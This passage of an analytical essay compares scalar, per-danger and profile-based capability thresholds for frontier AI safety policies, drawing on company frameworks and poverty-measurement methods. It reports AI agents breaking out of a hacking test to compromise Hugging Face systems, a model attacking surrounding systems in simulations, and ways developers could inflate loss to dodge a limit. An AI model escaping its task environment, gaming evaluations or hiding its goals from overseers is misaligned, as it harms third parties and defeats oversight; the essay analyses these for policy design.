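The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI. The choice of text made little difference, which weakens one of Ord's criticisms of OpenAI's figures, that newer models may score well on code because developers now train them on more of it. The larger doubt is whether the result would hold under a limit on pretraining loss, since no developer in the sample was working under one. If developers could not improve pretraining further, they would put more money and researchers into other ways of improving models, and models at a fixed loss might then improve faster than they did in Ivanov's data. They might instead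 improve more slowly if reinforcement learning brings diminishing gains on the same base model.

The sample also begins after the first reasoning models appeared, so it leaves out the biggest known jump at constant loss. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, AECI scores rose 22 points in eleven months, a faster rate than the ECI frontier has sustained since. A limit on loss would not have slowed this advance. Half speed is a reasonable estimate except in years when somebody finds a new way to use the same base model.

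Rules based on the scale of pretraining showed the same weakness. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that the turn to reasoning was undermining laws that assumed larger training runs were the way to make models more capable.

### Tokens and private test sets

A common limit also can't be set in loss per token, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

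Loss per token depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character text equally well, with the terms −ln(probability) adding up to 200 for each. If the first model's developer divides the text into 250 tokens and the second's divides it into 300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. Under a limit of 0.70, the first developer could continue and the second would have to stop, although their models are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both.

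In reply to this criticism, OpenAI's Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam said that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, and Ivanov made such a correction for all 19 of his models. But Davidmanheim's complaint is partly that it is unfair for a company that wants a common rule to leave its competitors to explain why the first version would put them at a disadvantage. The choice of tokens may also affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company did not correct for a change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, GPT-4o's loss per token would look worse than it should, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026.

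The choice of text is a harder problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, but Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare only its shape with OpenAI's, not its height. Code that follows strict conventions is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's sample might correspond to 0.60 or 0.80 on Anthropic's.

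Companies have a good reason to use private text, because a public test could end up in the training data, and the models would then have partly memorized it instead of predicting it. A common limit needs a text that every company's models can be tested on but that no company can train on. An independent body could keep such a text secret or collect new material for every round, as Ivanov did. New material changes the difficulty of the test, so the body would have to run older models on it as well and adjust the limit. It would also need access to the probabilities that unreleased base models assign to the text, and companies guard these probabilities closely.

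### Raising the loss on purpose

Companies usually want their test results to look as good as possible, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to want a worse result. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that a developer could surely raise a model's perplexity with only trivial harm to the abilities the developer cares about.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z because it assigns a probability of zero to every token containing one. If such a token appears in the test, the loss is infinite, however capable the model is. That would be easy to notice, but a developer could raise the loss more subtly. Suppose the developer trains a model to put 10% of its probability on nonsense tokens that never occur in real text and to divide the other 90% as before. Every real token's probability falls by a tenth, which adds −ln(0.9),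 or 0.105, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then score about 0.79 and appear to be well short of the limit. The relative probabilities of real tokens would be unchanged, and the developer could block the nonsense tokens when people use the model.

An inspector who looked at the probabilities would find this trick quickly. Other tricks would be harder to spot, because loss and accuracy can diverge even when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models. For perplexity to favour a more confident model, its accuracy must be high enough to make up for the added confidence. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, which gives a loss of 0.50. A second model is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident, and its loss is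 0.70 because confident mistakes add heavily to loss. The second model is more accurate, yet it would have more room to grow under a limit on loss.

Davidmanheim accepts that a company could easily sabotage its result on a given dataset, but still thinks the loss of a base model is harder to game than most of the alternatives. This seems plausible as long as nobody is trying to deceive. Researchers use loss to guide training runs, so a company that distorted it would need to keep accurate figures for internal use. An auditor would have a good chance of catching the difference with access to those figures, but almost none with only the published number.

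### Loss as one measure among several

Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements", so objections to loss alone aren't enough to reject the proposal. Its effect depends on how it combines the measures. The example above used two limits, a loss below 0.89 and an AECI of at least 145. If meeting either limit triggers the duty, it covers both GPT-4.5 and o3. If a model must meet both, the duty covers neither, and a developer could avoid it by inflating its model's loss, however capable the model was. Inflating the loss wouldn't help under the "either" version once the model's AECI reached 145.

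The "either" version also addresses much of Kaplan's main objection. A developer that had reached the limit on loss could continue using reinforcement learning, but only until its model reached the limit on the index. This version would do less about better training methods the developer might discover in the meantime. Stein-Perlman considers this a flaw in any limit on finished models and would prefer to cap companies' compute.

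Loss would still be useful alongside an index because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning has brought out the model's abilities and before most tests for dangerous ones are informative. GPT-4.5 looked unremarkable next to o3 on the ECI. But Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5, released fourteen months later, had a similar loss to GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158.7, 21 points higher. A low loss can thus indicate what later training may achieve with a base model. Loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become too easy.

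These strengths suit an early trigger better than a hard limit. A company could commit to telling a regulator, securing the model's weights and planning evaluations when the model's loss passes a certain level, and make any halt depend on tests of the finished model. It could do this now with its own tokens and private text, because it would only compare its models with their predecessors. A single limit for every company would require a shared test, a unit that doesn't depend on tokens, auditors who can see the base models, and agreement on what developers must show before they continue. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, a problem that even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't solve.

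## The case for a separate threshold for each danger

A developer that knows only a model's pretraining loss or ECI score can't tell whether to guard against biological weapons, hacking or neither. Supporters of vector thresholds instead work out the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, identify the abilities each one requires, and set a cut-off for each danger.

Safeguards also differ by danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes one access programme for security researchers and another for life-science organisations. For everyone else, the company's filters restrict troubleshooting of respiratory virus experiments and large-scale searches for software flaws. If a model were good at hacking but poor at biology, the virus filter would hinder biologists and protect almost nobody. Some safeguards serve several purposes. For example,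 encrypting a model's weights hinders a thief whatever the thief wants the model for.

This kind of policy also needs no ranking of whole models, because a developer compares each ability only with its own fixed level.

### From safety levels to named capabilities

The first version of Anthropic's policy was closer to a single scale. Anthropic (2023) assigned each model as a whole to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a system loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Claude 2 was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet reliable enough to add much risk.

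A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic's measure of this autonomy was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Either condition led to the same safeguards, so a model that reached ASL-3 only through its autonomy would still have needed strong protection against misuse.

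In October 2024, Anthropic began using "ASL" only for sets of safeguards, with named capability thresholds determining which set a model needed. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company wanted to target safeguards at specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model. It also turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further tests, because it had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

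In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two and added a second one for weapons. The version of May 2025 had these four thresholds, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
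| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 protection against both (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 protection against theft, and a written case that risks from the model's own goals are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 protection against theft, and a similar written case (expected) |

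AI R&D-4 does not require the ASL-3 protection against misuse, because an automated researcher is dangerous mainly if someone steals it or if it pursues goals of its own. AI R&D-5 is defined numerically by growth in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown by a factor of about 35 a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from more efficient algorithms and 3 from improvements after pretraining. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if it helped to fit two years of such growth into one, which is a factor of 35², or roughly 1,000.

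Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching it, arguing that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In doing so, it came close to saying that the ladder of levels had been a mistake. Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy around published reports on the risks of all its models.

### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

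OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models from low to critical in four categories: hacking, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The worst grade became the model's overall grade. GPT-4o, for example, got a low grade in three categories and a medium in persuasion, so its overall grade was medium. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model graded above medium.

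The worst-category rule lets a company score every model without deciding which is more capable overall, but it discards information the company needs to choose safeguards. A and B could both be rated "high", and the score would not show that one is dangerous in biology and the other in hacking.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this scheme with three "Tracked Categories" and two levels, and OpenAI was still using these levels to rate its models in November 2026. In simplified form, they are:

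| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice to create a known threat | Helps an expert to create a dangerous new one |
| Hacking | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
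| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Can improve itself through fully automated AI research |

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the duties attached to each level. A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI has since added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It partly overlaps with the older one.

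Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". To set one, the company analyses how a model could contribute to severe harm in a given area and looks for the lowest level of ability at which it could do so. The third version, from September 2025, covers CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. It recommends stronger protection against theft for models at the AI research levels than for those at the hacking level. The company also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to give itself time to respond. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

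### One duty for each crossing

All three companies' policies work in the same way, in that crossing any one threshold triggers the duty attached to it, whatever the model's other scores. With a cut-off of 70 for each danger, the four invented models would have these duties:

| Model | Biology | Hacking | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 40 | Biology |
| B | 40 | 75 | Hacking |
| C | 80 | 80 | Both |
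| D | 59 | 59 | Neither |

A and B are incomparable and have different duties, as they should under a safety policy. C dominates both and has the duties of both. More generally, a model that dominates another must have at least the same safeguards, so improving a model can never release its developer from a duty.

The policy does not need an overall ranking of models either. OpenAI can rate a model below High, High or Critical in each of three categories, which gives 27 possible combinations. A model rated Critical in hacking and below High elsewhere cannot be ranked against one rated High in all three. OpenAI does not have to decide which is worse, because each model's ratings determine what the policy requires for it.

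### Models that crossed one threshold but not another

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented example. OpenAI rated it Critical in hacking, treated it as High in biology and found it below High in AI self-improvement.

The hacking tests started with 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included some of the answers. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

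OpenAI's experts then asked Astra to attack two well-protected targets, a browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it no advice. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra needed only 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took over the operating system within 12 hours.

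Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges of the hardest type, which were built on real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which counts somewhat against a Critical rating. But OpenAI's definition requires success against hardened systems, and OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra achieve this twice.

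For AI self-improvement, OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, clearly more than Sol but below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

Two months later, OpenAI released two models together and rated both Critical in hacking and High in biology, but only GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

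Anthropic's weapons threshold was the first to prompt stronger safeguards. The company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had still not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

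These cases show that models reach different thresholds at different times. They are weaker evidence that models cannot be ranked, as OpenAI's record makes clear:

| Model | Biology | Hacking | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | High | Critical | Below High |
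| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | High | Critical | High |

Each row's ratings are at least as high as those in the row above, and at least one is higher. A supporter of a single general measure could therefore reproduce the whole table by putting four marks on one scale, one for each threshold crossing. The table would rule out a single scale only if it included one model rated High only in biology and another rated High only in hacking.

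Separate thresholds were still useful to OpenAI. Nobody could have known where to put the four marks without testing for each danger, and crossing each one called for different work. After the hacking rating, OpenAI isolated its test environments and delayed parts of Astra's development. A biology rating would not have required most of this.

### Many skills behind each danger

Biology and hacking each involve several abilities. At a workshop on the Critical level, OpenAI and 25 outside specialists identified several bottlenecks for someone developing a biological weapon, including coming up with ideas, designing something new, help in the laboratory and laboratory automation. One model could be better at design and another at laboratory work, in which case the two could not be ranked even within biology.

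This already happens. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published some of the scores next to Sol's:

| Biology test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| WCB | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Rebuilding published biological AI models | 83% | 69% |

The gap on the first test is too small to matter, but Sol was 6 points ahead on the second and Astra was 14 points ahead on the third. For the third test, SecureBio used a version of Astra that does not refuse dangerous requests. A developer could not clear Astra just by showing that it was weaker than Sol in biology. Astra's hacking skills were also uneven. In Irregular's shorter challenges, it averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws but 52% at avoiding detection.

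Supporters of separate thresholds reply that a company only has to decide whether a model would let someone complete a particular route to harm, which doesn't require ranking models overall or within a danger. For this purpose, Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a threat model describing who might attack, how they would do it, which necessary abilities they currently lack and what damage would follow. Astra's 52% at avoiding detection is reassuring if the attack fails once someone notices it, but not if the damage takes only minutes.

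Developers can sometimes avoid deciding how to combine skills by testing the whole route. OpenAI didn't need to weigh Astra's skill at finding flaws against its skill at exploiting them, because the browser attack required both and succeeded. In biology, where nobody can run the full test, experts have to judge whether strength in one part makes up for weakness in another.

Anthropic's testing schedule also still relied on a ranking. Under the 2025 policy, a new model needed a full assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. This meant either at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, measured on a weighted mixture of relevant tests, or six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and fine-tune models. A scalar threshold therefore determined when Anthropic had to check its vector thresholds. A model with a large gain in biology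 and little gain elsewhere might have stayed below the fourfold mark. The six-month rule would eventually have required an assessment, and the executive in charge of the policy could order one at any time.

### Combinations just below every threshold

D scores 59 on both abilities, so it triggers no duties under cut-offs of 70. That is the right result if biology and hacking each lead to harm on their own, but some plans need both. Someone might need moderate skill in biology to know which materials to order and moderate skill in hacking to get past a supplier's checks. D could be more useful to this person than A or B, each of which would fail at one of the two steps.

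Lowering the cut-offs only partly solves this. To cover D, at least one of them would have to fall to 59. If the biology cut-off fell to 59, the policy would also cover a model that scored 59 in biology and zero in hacking, although that model could not help with the second step. Any policy that covers D using a separate cut-off for each ability must also cover a lopsided model like this one.

Supporters can instead treat the combined plan as a separate danger and test for it from start to finish. OpenAI does something similar within hacking, where its threat model includes users who spread individually harmless steps across several accounts and products. The threshold is still a vector, with one more entry. But this approach works only for combinations that someone has thought of, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly, with ten abilities forming 45 pairs and 120 groups of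 three.

Safety margins help with combinations of abilities that nobody has foreseen, since a model just below a lowered threshold has less of every ability. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of six times the effective compute between a tested model and the danger level. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not advanced enough to justify a precise one. Instead, it had to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible when tests are poor. Meeting that burden takes more work as models improve, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6.

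An incident in 2026 showed that a model can cause harm before it reaches the level that triggers safeguards against that harm. During a hacking test at OpenAI, AI agents broke out of their task and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. In later simulations of such a test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. The harm depended on the models' inclinations as well as their skill, and a threshold for hacking ability covers only skill.

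*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) raised a related concern, noting that hacking was the only category that triggered safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

### Dangers without a threshold

A vector threshold covers only the dangers on its list, and companies disagree about what belongs there, most clearly about persuasion. OpenAI included persuasion in its 2023 framework but removed it in the 2025 version. It said it would instead address the risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and watching for violations. Anthropic left persuasion out in 2025 because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Google DeepMind added a threshold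 for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A very persuasive model could therefore trigger safeguards under Google DeepMind's thresholds but not under OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasons for removing the persuasion category unconvincing. He pointed out that the old Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interests. Whether such a model is possible matters more than other companies' views on persuasion, and removing the category doesn't make one less possible.

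Anthropic's 2025 policy set no threshold for hacking. The company instead listed it among abilities to investigate, partly because the same skills help defenders. Fifteen months later, OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the hacking abilities of a model like Astra would have prompted further study but no automatic upgrade in safeguards.

Supporters have two replies. The first is that a good policy includes a search for missing dangers. Anthropic's policy required the company to make a convincing case that it had not overlooked any route to substantial harm. OpenAI keeps a second list, "Research Categories", for dangers it does not yet understand well enough to track. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. A danger that is hard to measure therefore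 gets no threshold, however serious it is.

The other reply is that companies can revise the list. Anthropic added AI research in 2024 and promised in 2025 to reconsider every threshold whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Revision has worked reasonably well for dangers that grew slowly enough for companies to notice them. But it can also remove protections, as it did with persuasion. The companies that revise the lists also pay for the safeguards.

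An overall score can fill part of the gap by giving a general warning. OpenAI's report on the GPT-6.2 models includes the company's own version of the ECI alongside the results for its three categories.

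## The case for thresholds drawn through whole capability profiles

Model D scores 59 in both biology and hacking, so it escapes separate cut-offs of 70 even if someone could combine its two skills to cause harm. Supporters of profile thresholds would deal with D by naming the combination itself. Suppose experts judge that a score of 70 in either ability is dangerous on its own and that 55 in both is dangerous together. They can write this down as three profiles:

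| Danger | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Biology alone | 70 | 0 |
| Hacking alone | 0 | 70 |
| Both together | 55 | 55 |

The duty applies to any model that scores at least as high as one of these profiles on both abilities. A reaches the biology profile, B reaches the hacking profile, D reaches the combined one, and C reaches all three. A model that scores 59 in biology and zero in hacking reaches none of them, so the rule excludes it while still covering D. A biology cut-off of 59 would include that model.

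These three profiles define a trigger region, and every model falls inside or outside it, even if nobody can rank that model against the others.

### The lowest profiles in a region

If more ability never makes a model less dangerous, a region that contains one profile must also contain every profile that dominates it. Mathematicians call such a region an up-set. Its minimal profiles are the members that dominate no other member, so lowering any score in a minimal profile takes it out of the region. The three profiles in the table are minimal. Since no minimal profile dominates another, they form an antichain, a set in which no two profiles are comparable.

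When scores come in steps, such as whole numbers from 0 to 100, the minimal profiles describe the region completely. From any profile in the region, one can lower the scores one step at a time, staying inside the region, until no further step is possible. The final profile is minimal, and the original is at least as high on every ability. Comparing a model with the minimal profiles is therefore enough to tell whether the duty applies to it. *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2020) proves more generally that a list of minimal profiles can describe any division of a finite set of profiles into two groups, as long as the division respects dominance.

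A rule that is easy to state as an average can require a long list of minimal profiles. If the duty applies at an average of 58, whole-number scores give 85 minimal profiles, from 16 in biology and 100 in hacking to 100 in biology and 16 in hacking. Scores with one decimal place give 841. If scores can take any value, every point on the slanting line is minimal, so no finite list can express the rule. The three-profile rule above is easy to list but does not correspond to any average.

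### When more ability makes a model safer

This argument assumes that more ability never makes a model less dangerous, and there are reasons to doubt that. GPT-6 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet only Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in OpenAI's simulated tests. OpenAI may have trained Astra to behave better. It is also possible that a model that understands its instructions better causes fewer accidents, in which case a higher score on that ability would mean less danger.

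A developer can easily accommodate an ability that always reduces danger by reversing its scale, for example by scoring how often a model strays from its task instead of how reliably it stays within it. The proof by Bouyssou and colleagues requires only that each ability have a consistent direction, a condition they call linearity. If one level of an ability triggers the duty and a second level does not when the other scores are held at some fixed values, there must be no other values of those scores at which the second level triggers the duty and the first does not.

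Some abilities could break even this weaker condition, such as skill at predicting what a model's developers would object to. This skill helps a model whose goal is to behave well avoid mistakes, so a low score is worse for that model. But it also helps a model with harmful goals hide them, and in that case a high score is worse. Reversing the scale wouldn't solve the problem, because one of the two cases would still be scored the wrong way round.

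The assumption is much safer when the risk is misuse, because a criminal who steals a model can ignore any skill that doesn't help and can train away the model's tendency to refuse. Even where the assumption is doubtful, keeping it in a rule stops developers from escaping a duty by teaching a dangerous model something new. A test of the new skill would show only that the model can use it, not that it will.

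### One number for each duty

A supporter of scalar thresholds can object that a trigger region is just a number in disguise. For a single duty this is true. Suppose the duty applies to any model that scores at least 60 in either ability:

| Model | Average | Larger of the two excesses over 60 | Duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5 | 15 | yes |
| B | 57.5 | 15 | yes |
| C | 80 | 20 | yes |
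| D | 59 | −1 | no |

No cut-off on the average can flag A without also flagging D, because D has the higher average. Weighting the abilities differently doesn't help. A heavy weight on biology would put A above D, but it would put B below D. With any weights, A's and B's averages add up to 115, so at least one of them is 57.5 or lower, while D's is always 59. A cut-off of zero on the larger excess over 60 sorts all four models correctly.

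The same trick works for any finite list of minimal profiles. Compare the model with each profile in turn and note its smallest lead on any ability, counting a shortfall as negative. Then take the best result:

score = largest, over all minimal profiles, of the smallest value of (model's score − profile's score)

The score is zero or more exactly when the model is in the region. Under the three-profile rule at the start of this section, D gets 4, because it exceeds the combined profile by 4 points on both abilities, and the lopsided model with 59 and zero gets −11. But we can calculate these scores only after drawing the region, and we learn little from them about how dangerous a model is beyond which side of the boundary it is on.

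Ordinary points systems, in which each ability earns points and the duty starts at a certain total, can reproduce only some regions. Jones (2019) makes this point about poverty measures in *Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification*. Suppose a biological attack needs skill in both design and laboratory work, and a cyberattack needs skill in both finding flaws and exploiting them. The duty should apply to a model with either pair of skills, but not to one that has only design and flaw-finding, or only laboratory work and exploitation. In a points system, each dangerous pair must reach the required total, so the four skills together must be worth at least twice that total. But each harmless pair must fall short of it, so the same four skills must also be worth less than twice the total, which is impossible.

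A single score can fail when it has to determine several duties. Suppose model A needs only the biology safeguards, model B needs only the hacking safeguards, and one score determines both duties, each with its own cut-off. A's score must be higher than B's, because only A should reach the biology cut-off. But B's score must also be higher than A's, because only B should reach the hacking cut-off. No score can meet both conditions, however it is calculated.

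Several duties can share one number only if their trigger regions are nested, meaning that of any two regions, one lies entirely inside the other. Suppose two duties share a number, with cut-offs of 100 and 150. Every model that reaches 150 has also reached 100, so the second duty's region lies inside the first's. Conversely, if the regions are nested, a count of the regions that contain a model can serve as the shared number.

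OpenAI's policy works with one scale for each danger because the levels within each danger are nested. Every model that is Critical in hacking is also at least High, so the duties attached to those two levels can share a hacking scale. High in biology and High in hacking are not nested, because a model could reach either without the other. OpenAI's ratings have fitted a single scale so far, but how long that lasts depends on how often real models are incomparable.

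### Poverty lines with several dimensions

Economists who study poverty have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A person may be short of money, education or healthcare, and two people can be poor in ways that nobody can rank. *Partially Ordered Sets in Socio-Economic Data Analysis* (2025), an encyclopedia entry, notes that different kinds of poverty call for different remedies. AI capabilities in biology and hacking likewise call for different safeguards.

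Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a method with two kinds of cut-off. The first is a separate line for each dimension, below which a person counts as deprived in it. The second is the number of deprivations at which a person counts as poor. Setting that number at one includes everyone who is deprived in any dimension, while setting it at the total number of dimensions includes only people who are deprived in all of them. It can also be set in between, and Alkire and Foster cite a UNICEF report that counted children as extremely poor if they had at least two deprivations. Jones notes that the United Nations has used an index of this type since 2010, with ten dimensions and data from more than 100 countries.

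Alkire and Foster objected to adding up a person's circumstances and setting one threshold for the total, because this hides which needs are unmet and lets a surplus in one dimension make up for a shortage in another. Both objections also apply to an average capability score.

A safety policy could use the double cut-off in reverse, counting strengths instead of deprivations. For example, the duty might apply to any model that scores at least 60 on at least three of ten abilities. This rule has 120 minimal profiles, one for each group of three abilities, but can be stated in one sentence. It would also avoid a problem that Alkire and Foster describe. When there are many dimensions, counting anyone with a single deprivation as poor includes most of the population, while requiring deprivation in every dimension misses people with severe but not universal problems. Similarly, a policy that applied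 to models with a high score on any of ten abilities might cover nearly every leading model, while one that applied only to models with high scores on all ten would miss a dangerous model with one irrelevant weakness.

The method treats every group of three skills alike, even though skill in virus design, laboratory work and ordering materials may be far more dangerous than skill in three unrelated subjects. Permanyer and Riffe (2015), in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, criticise the double cut-off for ignoring many considerations that matter in deciding who is poor. It also ignores how far someone is from the line when the data consist only of ranked categories. For AI models, scores of 61 and 99 would count the same. *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* (2026) tries to remove this limitation.

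A method from Italian statisticians is closer to a profile threshold. Fattore, Maggino and Arcagni (2015), in *Exploiting Ordinal Data for Subjective Well-Being Evaluation*, studied how satisfied people in Italy were with four parts of their lives, using 39,571 survey responses. Answers ran from 1 (not at all satisfied) to 4 (very satisfied), which gives 256 possible profiles. Fattore and colleagues chose two of them as the edge of dissatisfaction:

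| Edge profile | Health | Money | Family | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two edge profiles can't be ranked against each other, since the first is worse for health and the second for money. Anyone whose answers are all at or below those of an edge profile counts as fully dissatisfied, and anyone above both edge profiles doesn't count as dissatisfied at all. Someone who is very satisfied with health and money but not at all satisfied with family and leisure is neither above nor below the edge.

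Fattore and colleagues give such people a score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of all complete, dominance-respecting rankings of the 256 profiles in which the person's profile is at or below at least one edge profile. There are far too many rankings to list, so they estimate the share from a sample.

The method is easier to follow with the four invented models. Suppose that A and B mark the edge of danger and that the aim is to score D. C dominates the other three, so it must come first in every ranking, and A, B and D can follow in any of six orders. D comes last in two of these orders and above A or B in the other four, so it scores two-thirds. (Fattore and colleagues would rank every possible profile, not just these four, so their figure could be different.)

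The score depends only on the shape of the ordering, not on any evidence about biology or hacking, so it isn't a two-thirds chance that D is dangerous. A regulator could still use it to decide which unclear cases to test first. But it would be a poor basis for deciding which models need safeguards, because it would replace a judgement about danger with a count of rankings.

### Cautious and lenient rules for unclear cases

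ELECTRE TRI, a family of methods for sorting cases into ordered categories, gives a definite answer for cases like D. It compares each case with a boundary profile. The method has two versions, and for a safety duty they work like this:

- Under the lenient rule, the duty applies only if the model is at least as high as the boundary.
- Under the cautious rule, the duty applies unless the boundary is higher than the model.

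On a single scale the two rules would be identical. With several criteria, as Bouyssou and Marchant (2014) explain in *On the relations between ELECTRE TRI-B and ELECTRE TRI-C*, they differ only when a case is incomparable with a boundary. In the simplest version, where one profile is higher than another only if it dominates it, a boundary at 60 in both abilities gives these results:

| Model | Position | Lenient rule | Cautious rule |
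|---|---|---|---|
| A | Incomparable with the boundary | no | yes |
| B | Incomparable with the boundary | no | yes |
| C | Above the boundary | yes | yes |
| D | Below the boundary | no | no |

The original names of the two rules can mislead when the rules are used for safety. Their inventors called the first rule "pessimistic" because it makes higher categories harder to reach, which is pessimistic if higher means better. But Bouyssou and Marchant note that the criteria can also measure riskiness. A higher category then means more danger, and the "pessimistic" rule is the more permissive of the two.

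The full method is more flexible. Each criterion has a weight, and a case counts as at least as high as the boundary if the criteria on which it reaches the boundary carry enough of the total weight. With three equally weighted abilities and a requirement of 60%, reaching the boundary on two is enough. A veto can override this if the case falls very far short on the remaining criterion, which would suit a danger that requires some degree of every skill. The method can also ignore small differences, such as gaps of up to 2 points. D's scores of 59 would then be level with the boundary, and both rules would apply the duty to D. This is sensible for noisy test scores, although it only moves the awkward case from 59 to 57.

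Companies that apply stronger safeguards when they can't rule out a dangerous ability already follow something like the cautious rule. Its drawback is that it tends to cover more models as more abilities are measured. In the simple version, a model with ten scores falls under the duty if even one is above the boundary, whereas the lenient rule covers only models that reach the boundary on all ten. Weighting the scores is a middle course, but someone has to justify the weights.

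A newer version, ELECTRE TRI-nB, allows several boundary profiles. Bouyssou and colleagues proved that it can describe every division of a finite set of profiles that respects dominance, including every division that a points system can produce. One of their examples has three criteria scored from 0 to 10, two boundary profiles, and a few settings for weights, small differences and vetoes. The same rule has 12 minimal profiles when scores are in half points and 192 when they are in tenths. A developer could publish the two boundary profiles and the settings in a few lines, but few readers could work out from them which models the duty would cover.

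### Measuring the profile of an AI model

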